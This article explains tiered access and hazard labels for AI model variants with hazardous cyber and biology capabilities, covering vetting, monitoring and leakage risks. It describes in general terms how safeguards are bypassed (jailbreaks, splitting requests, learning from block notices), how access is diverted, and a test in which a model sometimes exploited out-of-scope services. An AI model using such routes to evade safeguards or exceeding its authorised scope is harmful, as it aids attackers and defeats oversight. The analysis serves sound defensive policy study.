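# Tiered access and warning labels for hazardous AI models

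## What access tiers, hazard labels and diversion are

Tiered access means releasing an artificial intelligence (AI) model in several versions. The public gets a version that refuses dangerous requests, and only people the developer has vetted get a version that answers them. Anthropic and OpenAI, two American AI companies, sell models this way.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, are a current example of tiered access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as "the same underlying model". Anyone can use Fable, but a classifier (a separate AI system) screens requests and answers and blocks those it identifies as hazardous, such as a request to write an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw). Another Anthropic model then answers in Fable's place: Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus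 5 for biology, as Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports. Organisations that need the blocked work done can apply through a verification programme for Mythos, which costs the same as Fable.

Fable and Mythos are *capability variants*, versions of one AI system that differ in what they can do or which requests they refuse. Mythos is the *permissive variant*, which answers hazardous requests that the public version refuses. An *access tier* is a group of users who may use a given variant, together with the conditions they must meet. *Vetting* is checking applicants' identity, employer and purpose to decide who enters a tier. A *hazard label* is a name, notice, licence term or documentation entry warning that a variant is dangerous or identifying its intended users. *Diversion* occurs when a restricted variant,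 or access to it, reaches people outside its tier.

The boundary of an access tier can be unclear even in the written rules. Help Net Security notes that business customers outside the cyber verification programme can still use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks the repairs. They get the permissive variant, but only within that product.

### How variants differ

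Fable and Mythos differ in the safeguards around the model. When Anthropic launched the first pair in June 2026, it said that more than 95% of Fable sessions never triggered the switch to the weaker model, and that in those sessions Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos. The company also planned a variant for biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cybersecurity ones still on. One trained model can therefore have as many variants as there are useful combinations of safeguards. The switch depends on the fallback model being weaker. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests that Fable passed to it.

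A developer can also train a model further so that it refuses less, as OpenAI seems to have done with GPT-6 Cyber, which it released in November 2026. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* describes a model built to find and exploit security flaws, which OpenAI offers to a small group of vetted customers. Newsbricks' *OpenAI Introduces GPT-6 Cyber for Security Testing* (2026) adds that OpenAI fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a narrower range of tasks) and engineered it to refuse less, so that it carries out 96% of exploit-building requests. The extra training also appears to have made the model more skilled. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), citing CyberScoop, reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Cyber beats GPT-6 Astra, its general flagship, on most cybersecurity tasks even when Astra does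 not refuse.

Sometimes the restricted variant is a more capable model with no public version. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software infrastructure, because it did not yet have safeguards it trusted for a general release.

Some permissive variants have no access tier. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter, including to remove the safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites older work in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing, and another experiment that needed roughly a hundred training examples. These figures come from an earlier generation of models and may not hold for current ones. With any open-weight model,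 though, once the file is on someone else's computer, the developer can no longer monitor its use, update its safeguards or withdraw it.

### What a tier does and what a label does

An access tier prevents people without an approved account from using a model's permissive variant, whatever they have read or intend. The developer enforces this by keeping the model on its own servers. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes this arrangement as a centralised access point, where the developer can monitor how people use the model and cut off those who abuse it.

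A label prevents harm only if someone reads it and chooses to comply. GPT-6 Cyber has both a label, OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity rating, and an access tier. If OpenAI kept the rating but dropped the tier, the rating would not stop anyone who wanted an exploit, and it might well help them choose a suitable model.

How much that matters depends on who the *unintended user* is, meaning anyone outside the tier who obtains the variant. A careless user means no harm. She might be a programmer who picks the permissive variant because it refuses less, then uses it on a system she has no authority to test. A clear label could stop her by telling her that the variant is dangerous. A curious user wants to see what the model will do. A login page and an application form are probably enough trouble to deter him, but a warning could either put him off or attract him. A malicious user wants the variant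 because he already knows it is dangerous, so only an access restriction that he can't get around can stop him.

Existing frameworks group people slightly differently. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on an early text generator, described three levels of malicious actor, including people who were "simply curious". In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) separate misuse, where the user is an adversary, from mistakes, where the AI system causes harm that nobody intended. They argue that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, can do much to prevent harm when there is no adversary. Warning labels for careless users seem to belong with that engineering. The paper lists access restrictions among the defences against misuse.

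### From staged release to structured access

Access tiers developed from the simpler idea of releasing a model slowly. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text, but published only the smallest of its four sizes, with 124 million parameters. The 355-million version followed in May, the 774-million version in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. This *staged release* was meant to leave time between steps to study the risks and benefits as the model grew.

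The staged release of GPT-2 included a small access tier. Four research organisations analysed the full-size model before the public could use it, and OpenAI published a standard legal agreement for such sharing. One of the four, a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute, showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. Meanwhile, by August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five outside groups that had replicated the model.

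When OpenAI published the last size of GPT-2, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and conceded that motivated actors could replicate such models without any release. It also published a model card, a short document on the model's known problems that served as an early hazard label. GPT-2 is weak evidence that staging works. The absence of misuse could mean that the precaution worked, but it could equally mean that the model was too weak to be worth abusing, and OpenAI expected misuse to become likelier as generated text grew more reliable. Staging is also temporary, since anyone could get the weights after nine months.

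*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) argues that developers should move beyond the approach OpenAI took with GPT-2, which was to choose which files to release. Shevlane calls this selective disclosure. He objects that model size is a crude means of control, since the smaller models were worse at everything and not just at writing fake news, and that recipients could modify whatever they downloaded. His alternative, *structured access*, treats a model as both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use without having a copy. The developer keeps the information and lets people use the tool. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

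Two sets of controls make this work. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. The developer can build them into the software (a model that will not answer certain requests) or into the procedure (a check on the applicant). Modification and reproduction controls stop the user from altering or rebuilding the system to escape the use controls. Shevlane briefly mentions "tiered access for different types of actors" as one option for a developer that keeps the model on its own servers. He sets aside licences, a legal method that developers could use alongside these controls.

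Shevlane argues against relying on disclosure alone because users either know too little to use the technology or know enough to use it for anything. For example, researchers at Microsoft released the chatbot DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its answers were often offensive. Users got the whole chatbot if they found substitute code online and nothing usable otherwise. Shevlane acknowledges the objection that structured access concentrates power in the developer, who may also have a commercial interest in who gets what. He replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access, and that publishing a model gives people the freedom to use it but no say in how others use it. The strength of this reply depends on what outside rules actually exist.

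*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts developers' releases from 2018 to 2022 into six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted (the user types into the developer's own page), access through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. Developers separately choose whether to gate a release or make it public, for both hosted and downloadable models. For instance, a developer can let only approved researchers download the weights. Solaiman considered this kind of gating unreliable because researchers share things within their circles, but still thought it was a worthwhile barrier.

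More recently, Toh and Jain proposed three tiers of access, for learning, exploration and frontier work. Regulators, not developers, would decide who belongs in each tier. The proposal separates how capable a system may become from who may obtain a given capability, two questions that people debating open and closed models tend to merge. Toh and Jain do not claim that tiers eliminate misuse.

### Routes of diversion

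A restricted variant can leak as a file. An outsider may steal the weights from the developer's servers, an insider may copy them, or an approved recipient may send them to a friend. Solaiman gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights leaked 12 days after its maker first offered it as a hosted service. A leaked file is the worst case for a developer, because the developer cannot take the information back and each new holder can pass it on.

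More often, perhaps, what could travel is access, while the model stays where it is. An outsider may steal a vetted user's password, or the user may lend it. Solaiman adds screen-sharing, and notes that the releasing organisation cannot fully monitor any of this. A customer may resell access. An applicant may lie about her employer or her purpose, and then the vetting process itself hands over the variant, to an account that looks perfectly in order. An employee of an approved organisation may run requests for someone outside it. In all these cases the developer can close the account once it notices, so the damage depends a good deal on how quickly it notices. (An approved user who turns the variant to harm on his own behalf has not diverted anything. There the vetting has failed.)

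Shah and colleagues divide the defences the same way. Security measures protect the weights against theft, deployment measures deal with people who use the intended interface, and a developer can be good at one and poor at the other.

In a *safeguard bypass*, a user gets hazardous output from the public variant without obtaining the restricted one. The usual method is a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing or splitting up requests so that the safeguards fail to catch them. How much the user gains depends on how the variants differ. Fable and Mythos are the same model, so a user who fully defeated Fable's classifiers would in effect have Mythos. A user who defeats Astra's safeguards gets only Astra's abilities, which OpenAI says fall short of GPT-6 Cyber's on most tasks. Anthropic said in June that outside testers had found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in over 1,000 hours of a bug bounty, but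 that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks complete prevention is probably impossible and aims to make bypass slow and costly.

Distillation also doesn't count as diversion. In distillation, outsiders collect a model's answers in bulk and train their own model on them. This gives them a *substitute*, which has some or all of the original model's capability but may have none of its safeguards. Anthropic says this happens at industrial scale.

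### What would count as success

A tier that leaks has not necessarily failed, and a tier that never leaks has not necessarily succeeded. The fair comparison is with the two simpler policies that the developer could have chosen: give the permissive variant to everyone, or give it to no one. Let *H* be the harm that people do with the hazardous capability and would not otherwise have done, and *B* the benefit that legitimate users lose because they cannot get it. The total loss under any policy is

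$$L = H + B$$

and tiers succeed if

$$L_{\text{tiers}} < L_{\text{all}} \quad \text{and} \quad L_{\text{tiers}} < L_{\text{none}}.$$

If everyone gets the variant, *B* is zero and *H* is at its maximum. If no one gets it, *B* is at its maximum and *H* falls to whatever bypass of the public variant still allows, while tiered access leaves some of both. Diversion and abuse by vetted users add to *H*, and *false positives* (harmless requests blocked or legitimate applicants rejected) add to *B*.

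An access tier should be compared with both open release and withholding the variant, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose open release would cause 100 units of harm, and withholding the variant would cause no harm but forfeit 40 units of benefit. A tier that allows 15 units of harm and leaves legitimate users 10 units worse off has a total loss of 25, which is better than either alternative. If more diversion raises the harm to 35, the total loss is 45. The tier is still much better than open release, but withholding the variant is now better than the tier.

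The terms are hard to measure because nobody observes the outcomes of the two policies that the developer did not choose. Anthropic reports about 55% fewer blocked requests with Fable 5.2 than with its predecessor, but this is only a rough guide to *B*, since one blocked vaccine project may matter more than a thousand blocked idle questions. *H* is even harder to measure because it counts only harm that would not have happened anyway. If attackers can do nearly as well with an open-weight model, even a tier that no attacker can enter prevents little harm, and it still burdens legitimate users. According to TechCrunch reporting relayed by The Vanguard USA, some security researchers already say that limits on OpenAI's tier for defenders leave them worse off than attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

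## How AI developers' access tiers work in practice

OpenAI and Anthropic opened their first access tiers for cybersecurity between February and April 2026, and by October both had reorganised them. Nobody can reliably tell a request's purpose from its wording. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The user may want to fix the code or break into a system that runs it. Blocking such requests obstructs honest security work, but answering them all helps some attackers, so both companies decided to check the user as well as the request.

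### How the programmes grew

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February, alongside a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. The programme was for security workers whose legitimate requests the safeguards might block. Researchers who wanted a still more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only group. OpenAI expected many models with similar skills, some of them open-weight, to be widely available soon, and wanted defenders to have its best tools first. In April it added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant for vetted users. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities.

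By May OpenAI had three access levels, according to its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with classifiers that blocked less of their work. A smaller group of defenders responsible for critical infrastructure got GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained mainly to refuse less and did not expect to be much more skilled than GPT-5.5. In June OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber to be "more permissive and more capable", according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

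In August, OpenAI introduced two tiers with new names, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, which its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes. OpenAI's public models have two layers of protection: systems that screen requests, and the model's own trained tendency to refuse. Blue removes the screening for cybersecurity work but keeps the model's tendency to refuse. Red gives the user a different model, trained for security research and trained to refuse less. The first new Red model was GPT-5.6-Cyber. GPT-6 Cyber followed in November, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave it first to selected Red customers and plans to extend it to the rest.

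Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 partners it had chosen, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google. In June it added 150 more organisations, including companies in power, water, healthcare and communications, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic also ran a separate scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, which CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* describes as giving vetted security teams looser safeguards on the Opus and Sonnet models. When it expanded Glasswing, Anthropic said it also meant to offer Mythos-class capabilities to many more organisations through the verification programme.

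It did so on 6 October by merging the two. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers, which all include the company's strongest models but differ in what the safeguards allow. Defense Access covers work such as investigating break-ins and analysing malicious software. Red Team Access adds penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weak points. Specialized Access has the fewest blocks and is for organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that Red Team users still face real-time blocks on actions that could cause physical harm or widespread disruption, such as deploying ransomware.

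### Applying for access

*Cyber Verification Program* (2026), an Anthropic help page, lists the entry requirements for the company's programme. An applicant signs in to an online portal and registers as an individual or a business. An individual needs a passport or other official photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A business also gives its legal name, address and registration number. The applicant then describes the security work, attests to certain security controls and accepts the terms. Defense Access requires no further steps, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

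Red Team Access is open only to organisations, and they have to show a record. A testing firm can offer any one of four proofs in its own name:

- authority to assign entries in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software flaws
- full membership of FIRST, an association of incident response teams
- a recent credit for a flaw in the CVE list
- a recognised testing accreditation.

A smaller firm with none of these must have been in business for at least a year and employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates. It also needs public information about its services and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the last 12 months. An in-house team must prove that its employer runs a serious security programme, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic asks for evidence that it can check independently, and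 warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. It aims to decide within two weeks, but high demand has made reviews slower.

For Specialized Access, the organisation must show that it has authority to test critical systems and explain which tasks it can't accomplish in the Red Team tier. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Existing Glasswing members moved into this tier without new approval for the models they already used, so their access to those models still depends mostly on their original selection.

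These checks are much better at establishing who an applicant is than what she will do. At the Defense tier, reviewers rely largely on the applicant's own description of the work's purpose. At the Red Team tier, a CVE credit or a certificate shows competence, and a firm with a public reputation has something to lose, but a skilled attacker might well hold the same certificate. Meeting one of the criteria doesn't guarantee approval, so Anthropic's reviewers may catch some of these cases. The requirement that someone authorise each test in advance bears more directly on what the applicant will do, but it still depends on her word, at least when she applies.

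An honest organisation can still be a poor candidate for access. The October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) listed diversion, a risk that an identity check would miss, among the factors that could count against an applicant. Anthropic considers the legal environment in which the organisation operates and whether someone could compel it to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they are more likely to pass the capability on or put it to another use.

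Anthropic lets applicants it turns down try again after seven days. An applicant who asks for a higher tier but qualifies only for a lower one gets the lower one in the meantime. This helps legitimate firms that forgot a document, but presumably also helps dishonest applicants learn which evidence works.

OpenAI describes its vetting for Daybreak more briefly, listing identity verification, legal attestations and restrictions to approved uses. It directs most defenders to the Blue tier. The Red tier requires separate approval and setup, even for Blue members. Both tiers accept individuals as well as organisations, whereas Anthropic gives individuals nothing above Defense Access, so a lone researcher can in principle get a more permissive variant from OpenAI.

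### Keeping access inside the tier

Once a developer approves a customer, access can still leak through stolen passwords, careless sharing or resale. Since 1 September 2026, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to log in with hardware security keys. A thief who tricks a user into typing a password on a fake website still can't log in without this small physical device, so the login is called phishing-resistant. Under the May rules, organisations could instead attest that their own login system was phishing-resistant.

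Anthropic puts similar demands on its two upper tiers and will extend phishing-resistant login to Defense Access from 15 December 2026. It also restricts API keys, which programs use in place of passwords. Anyone who copies a key can use the account, and programmers sometimes leave keys in files that other people can read. Until 15 December, keys for Defense Access expire within seven days, and after that date Anthropic won't accept long-lived keys for the tier. In its own developer console, Anthropic already requires organisations in the upper tiers to turn the keys off.

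An organisation can give Red Team Access to up to 75 people and Specialized Access to up to 25, all of whom must belong to the team named in its application. If an organisation using the developer console exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose access until the number of users is back within the limit. Defense Access has no default limit on users. On Anthropic's Team plan, a subscription for groups, approval for Defense Access covers every user because the plan can't separate security staff from everyone else. Team customers therefore can't follow Anthropic's advice to give access only to people who do security work.

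Software enforces some of these rules, such as the limit on users and the expiry of keys. Others depend on the organisation's declaration. An applicant for Red Team Access, for example, attests that it carries out background checks, controls the devices its staff use and restricts outbound network connections.

By default, an organisation may use the programme only on its own code, products and infrastructure, and it needs separate approval to serve clients. A security firm can apply to run a managed service, in which its staff operate the model and clients see only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Since October, Anthropic has also taken applications for "constrained products", defensive tools whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model. A firm that serves customers without approval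 breaks the terms and can lose its place in the programme. Restricting direct access is sensible, because a client who can prompt Mythos gains far more than one who receives a list of flaws in his own software.

Both companies monitor what approved users do. Anthropic requires data retention to look for misuse, and by default its staff can review conversations that automated systems flag. In June, it set a 30-day retention period for Mythos-class models, with a log of each time a person views the data. Some exempt organisations may use the programme without retention, but only for internal work. Anthropic is preparing a way for eligible customers to store the data on infrastructure they control. Until then, Anthropic would presumably find misuse by the exempt organisations the hardest to reconstruct.

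With GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI added protections against stolen credentials and monitoring for actions outside the user's authorisation. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, also reports that the model checks in with OpenAI more often during high-risk requests. The table compares the two companies' controls.

| | OpenAI: Daybreak Blue and Red | Anthropic: Defense Access | Anthropic: Red Team and Specialized Access |
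|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Individuals and organisations | Organisations only |
| Vetting | Identity check and legal attestations; separate approval for Red | Identity or business check and a description of the work | Also evidence of a testing record; for Specialized, authority to test critical systems and a review with the US government |
| Account security | Hardware keys for individuals | Multi-factor login, phishing-resistant from 15 December 2026 | Phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices, background checks; for Specialized, also single sign-on |
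| Logging and monitoring | Monitoring for misuse and, with GPT-6 Cyber, for work outside the authorised scope | Automated flags, with human review by default | Same as Defense Access |
| Data retention | No period in the August announcement; customers can opt out of having their data used for training | Compulsory, with exemptions for some organisations | Same as Defense Access |
| Revocation | No procedure in the August announcement | Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies | Same as Defense Access |

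Because the models stay on the developers' servers, a developer can also withdraw a variant from everyone at once. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it suspended after their launch and later restored.

### What each tier answers

OpenAI's May announcement gives two examples of how responses to the same request differ by access level. In the first, a user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in React Server Components, part of a popular toolkit for building websites. The default GPT-5.5 either stops with a notice or offers something safer, such as a program that checks whether a site runs an affected version. With Trusted Access, the same model writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on.

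The second comparison continues from the first, with the user asking the model to run the exploit against a live server at a named address. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declines and proposes checks on systems that the user owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the attack and reports that it worked against a local test service. The published request contains no proof that the user is authorized to attack the named server. At this access level, protection against an unlawful attack has to come mostly from vetting and monitoring, because the wording of the request no longer triggers a refusal.

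The August announcement compares responses to one request at four settings. The user asks for a tool for Apple computers that bypasses the prompts protecting stored passwords and decrypts Chrome's cookies. Cookies can keep a person logged in to websites, so the tool would be useful to thieves as well as security testers. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's general model at the time, refused both with its full safeguards and in Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber also refused, even though it was a Red model. Only its successor GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI's most permissive variant, complied.

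OpenAI also measured the difference across a larger set of requests, including ones for exploit chains and ways to get past a login. It called the result the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with its normal safeguards and 2.0% in Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%.

The step from 1.5% to 2.0% may be small because the model itself refuses nearly all of these requests, so removing the outer screening changes almost nothing. Blue is meant to help defenders, and it should make more difference to ordinary defensive work, such as analysing malicious software, which this test wasn't designed to measure. For advanced offensive work, the main boundary is between Blue and Red. GPT-6 Astra, the later general model, shows the same pattern. In Daybreak Blue, it refused every task in a test of building exploits for known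 flaws in programs such as GitLab and PostgreSQL, according to kv.by's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber*, a Russian-language news report.

The "completion rate" is misleadingly named because it measures how often a model responds to a request, and a response may contain an exploit that doesn't work. GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95.0% of OpenAI's requests but scored only 32.1% on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a given flaw in a remote target. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym and, according to Newsbricks, carries out 96% of exploit-building requests. The two kinds of test use different tasks, so the gap between their results is not an exact failure rate, but the 95% figure greatly overstates the chance of getting a working attack.

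A model that is more willing to help can be less skilled at some tasks. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did better than the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber on OpenAI's test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to the specialised model's shorter reports. Sol also did better on a hard test of attacking Chrome's JavaScript engine when each model had 300 turns. In August, much of what Red gave its users was a model more willing to comply with their requests.

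Anthropic published a test that measures both how often each tier's safeguards block the model and how often the model succeeds. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten multi-stage cyber operations, and made five attempts at each with each tier's safeguards. The public safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. The Defense Access safeguards blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. The Red Team safeguards blocked none, and the model completed 34. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) adds that the model succeeded 67.6% of the time with no safeguards, almost the same as the 68% with the Red Team safeguards.

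The public and Red Team variants behaved clearly differently in this test. The Defense tier blocks less than its description implies, since four simulated attacks got through even though such attacks belong to the tier above. A block "at some point" may also come after the model has already helped an attacker. The test had only ten challenges, so the exact rate deserves little weight. It also can't distinguish Red Team from Specialized Access, probably because it contains few of the actions against critical systems that only the highest tier allows.

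OpenAI has also created something like a tier below the default, so checks on users can reduce their access as well as expand it. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it trained the model to be able to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk.

Within the Red tier, OpenAI has tried to train GPT-6 Cyber to stay on the targets its user has authorised. In one test, OpenAI gave the model the chance to exploit a service outside the permitted scope. The model refrained in 99.93% of trials, and in all of them when it had additional safety instructions. This helps prevent the model from attacking systems outside the scope of a legitimate security test, but it does much less to stop a dishonest user, who can tell the model that a victim's servers are in scope.

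### Handing a request to a weaker model

At the launch of Fable 5, the classifiers that route risky requests to Opus 4.8 covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts at distillation. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI website, also lists requests about building cutting-edge AI. Users see a message when Opus takes over. Fable also has a setting to refuse risky requests instead of routing them to Opus.

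If Anthropic's classifiers flag a biologist's harmless question, the biologist still gets an answer from a capable model, though not the best one. False positives therefore do less harm than they would if every flag meant a refusal, so Anthropic can flag more requests. At launch, Anthropic said it had tuned the classifiers cautiously so that it could release the model sooner, and that they would sometimes flag harmless requests.

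Anthropic tested the classifiers on cyberattack tasks with Fable set to refuse, and the model made no progress on any of them, but nobody tried to evade the safeguards in that test. An outside partner that Anthropic doesn't name did try, using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful requests. Those requests were all single messages. An attacker can instead spread the work over many innocent-looking requests, which is one reason Anthropic gives for keeping data for 30 days.

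### Names, ratings and notices

Most of the labels on these variants indicate who should use them, and few warn of danger. Fable and Mythos are names that mean nothing to a newcomer. OpenAI's *Daybreak Red*, a public documentation page for programmers, gives the identifier that programs use to call the model. The identifier is an alias for the latest Red model, which in September was GPT-5.6-Cyber. The page describes the model as being for approved defenders doing authorised research and states that it needs separate approval, but doesn't warn about what the model could do if misused. Anyone can read the page and learn that a more permissive model exists, but they can't use it without approval.

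OpenAI's risk ratings are closer to a true hazard label, but they measure capability and are a poor guide to which variant refuses attack requests. GPT-6 Astra, the public general model, is rated "Critical" but refuses most of these requests. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) explains that OpenAI does not make all of Astra's cybersecurity capabilities equally accessible. The restricted GPT-6 Cyber is also rated "Critical" and accepts nearly all attack requests, while the permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber has the lower rating of "High".

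The notices that users see come from the public variants. In OpenAI's May example, GPT-5.5 displayed a notice that it had flagged the chat for possible cybersecurity risk, with a suggestion to rephrase the request if this seemed wrong and a link for applying to Trusted Access. Such a notice directs legitimate users to the tier they need, but it also shows attackers that their wording triggered the safeguard and invites them to try again. Fable's message about the switch to Opus gives similar feedback. Switching silently would deprive attackers of that clue, but it would also leave honest users with worse answers and no explanation.

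### Access for biologists

Joining a cybersecurity programme does not lift the safeguards on biological research, which remain in place even in Anthropic's highest cyber tier. Anthropic planned to offer its variant for biologists through a separate programme, starting with a small number of researchers from life science organisations working on both basic science and medical applications.

Fable 5 originally sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, although Anthropic's older classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic said it was no longer sure that blocking this narrow set was enough. It cited a test in which models predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of an adeno-associated virus, a type of virus doctors use to carry gene therapies into cells. Mythos-class models did better than specialised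 protein models, without training for the task. The same skill could help a company design a treatment or help someone design a dangerous virus, and a classifier often cannot distinguish the two from the request alone. Anthropic expected to narrow the safeguards later, so the programme for biologists was partly a way to serve legitimate researchers until then.

### How many of the wrong people get in

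Neither company's programme documents give the number of applicants, refusals or later removals. OpenAI says that "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak, and Anthropic reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. These figures indicate the size of one programme and the benefits of the other, but not how often unsuitable applicants are admitted.

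Even a full count of refusals and removals would omit the most important group, the impostors whom nobody catches, because the company's records list them as legitimate customers. A low number of removals could mean good vetting or poor monitoring, and outsiders could not tell which. To estimate how often reviewers accept impostors, someone would have to submit false applications, with invented firms and borrowed credentials, and count the acceptances. The published tests start after vetting, with a user whom the company has already placed in a tier, and measure what the model will do for that user.

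## What theory predicts about screening, leaks and substitutes

To work out how much harm its access tier prevents, a developer needs to know more than how many impostors its reviewers admit. Some of the people it turns away will get the restricted variant from someone else, and others will do part of the damage with a different model. A short formula combines the effects of screening errors, leaks and substitutes.

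### How much misuse survives a tier

Set the harm that malicious people would do if everyone could use the permissive variant at 1. Let *m* be the share of malicious applicants whom reviewers admit, *d* the share of rejected ones who get the variant by diversion, and *s* the fraction of its harm that the rest can do with a substitute. The share of the harm that survives the tier is

$$R = m + (1-m)\,[\,d + (1-d)\,s\,].$$

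Suppose, using invented numbers, that reviewers admit 5% of malicious applicants, 10% of the rejected get the variant anyway, and a substitute allows 60% of the harm. Then *R* = 0.05 + 0.95 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.60) = 0.658, so 65.8% of the harm remains. With the same vetting and leak protection but no substitute, *s* is zero and 14.5% remains.

The harm that the tier prevents has a simpler form:

$$1 - R = (1-m)(1-d)(1-s).$$

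Because the three factors multiply, a low value of one limits what the others can achieve. In the illustration with a substitute, perfect vetting would reduce the surviving harm only from 65.8% to 64%. Ending diversion as well would reduce it to 60%, the harm people can do with the substitute alone.

The tier looks much better if *H*, the harm in the comparison of policies, counts only harm that people would not otherwise have done. Open release then adds 40 points of harm to the 60 that the substitute already allows, and the tier adds 5.8. The tier therefore blocks 85.5% of the harm it could block, although 65.8% of the total harm under open release still happens. The 85.5% figure is the right one for judging the tier, but potential victims would notice the 34.2% reduction in total harm.

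The formula assumes that every malicious person applies once, would do as much harm as the others and never gives up. People who never apply can count as rejected. The formula also assumes that monitoring stops none of the impostors reviewers admit. Shah and colleagues suggest restricting users who often trigger safety monitors, which would reduce the harm from admitted impostors below what the formula predicts.

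However, Anthropic allows repeat applications, which raise an applicant's chance of getting in. Someone with an independent 5% chance each time would have a 22.6% chance of getting in within five attempts. That chance would be lower if reviewers recognised returning applicants.

Differences in skill could matter more. Suppose one malicious applicant in ten is skilled, and this group accounts for 80% of the potential harm. If reviewers admit 30% of the skilled applicants and 2.2% of the other malicious ones, they still admit 5% overall, but those they admit account for about 24% of the potential harm. With no substitute, the surviving share then rises from 14.5% to 32%. However, skilled attackers can probably do more with a substitute, so the variant may add less to what they can already do.

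The formula can also include a safeguard bypass. A complete bypass belongs in *d* when the two variants are the same model, as with Fable and Mythos, and in *s* when the public model is weaker.

### Where a label enters the model

A hazard label can change how many people attempt misuse, though it blocks nobody. If *a* is the ratio of attempts with the label to attempts without it, the surviving harm becomes *aR*. A label that deters people lowers *a*, but it may also raise *d*, because people learn from it that a more permissive variant exists and what to look for.

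Suppose a label persuades 5% of malicious people to give up misuse altogether, but raises *d* from 0.10 to 0.15. With the 60% substitute, the surviving harm falls slightly, from 65.8% to 64.3%. With no substitute, it rises from 14.5% to 18.3%. Advertising the variant does more damage when there is no substitute because the people who obtain it would otherwise have no way to do the harm.

The result also depends on what deterred people do next. If they switch to the 60% substitute, the surviving harm rises to 67.3%, and the label does net harm even where substitutes are good. Experiments on warnings can help measure how many people a label deters, but lower interest in the labelled product does not show that harm has fallen.

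### How many honest applicants vetting rejects

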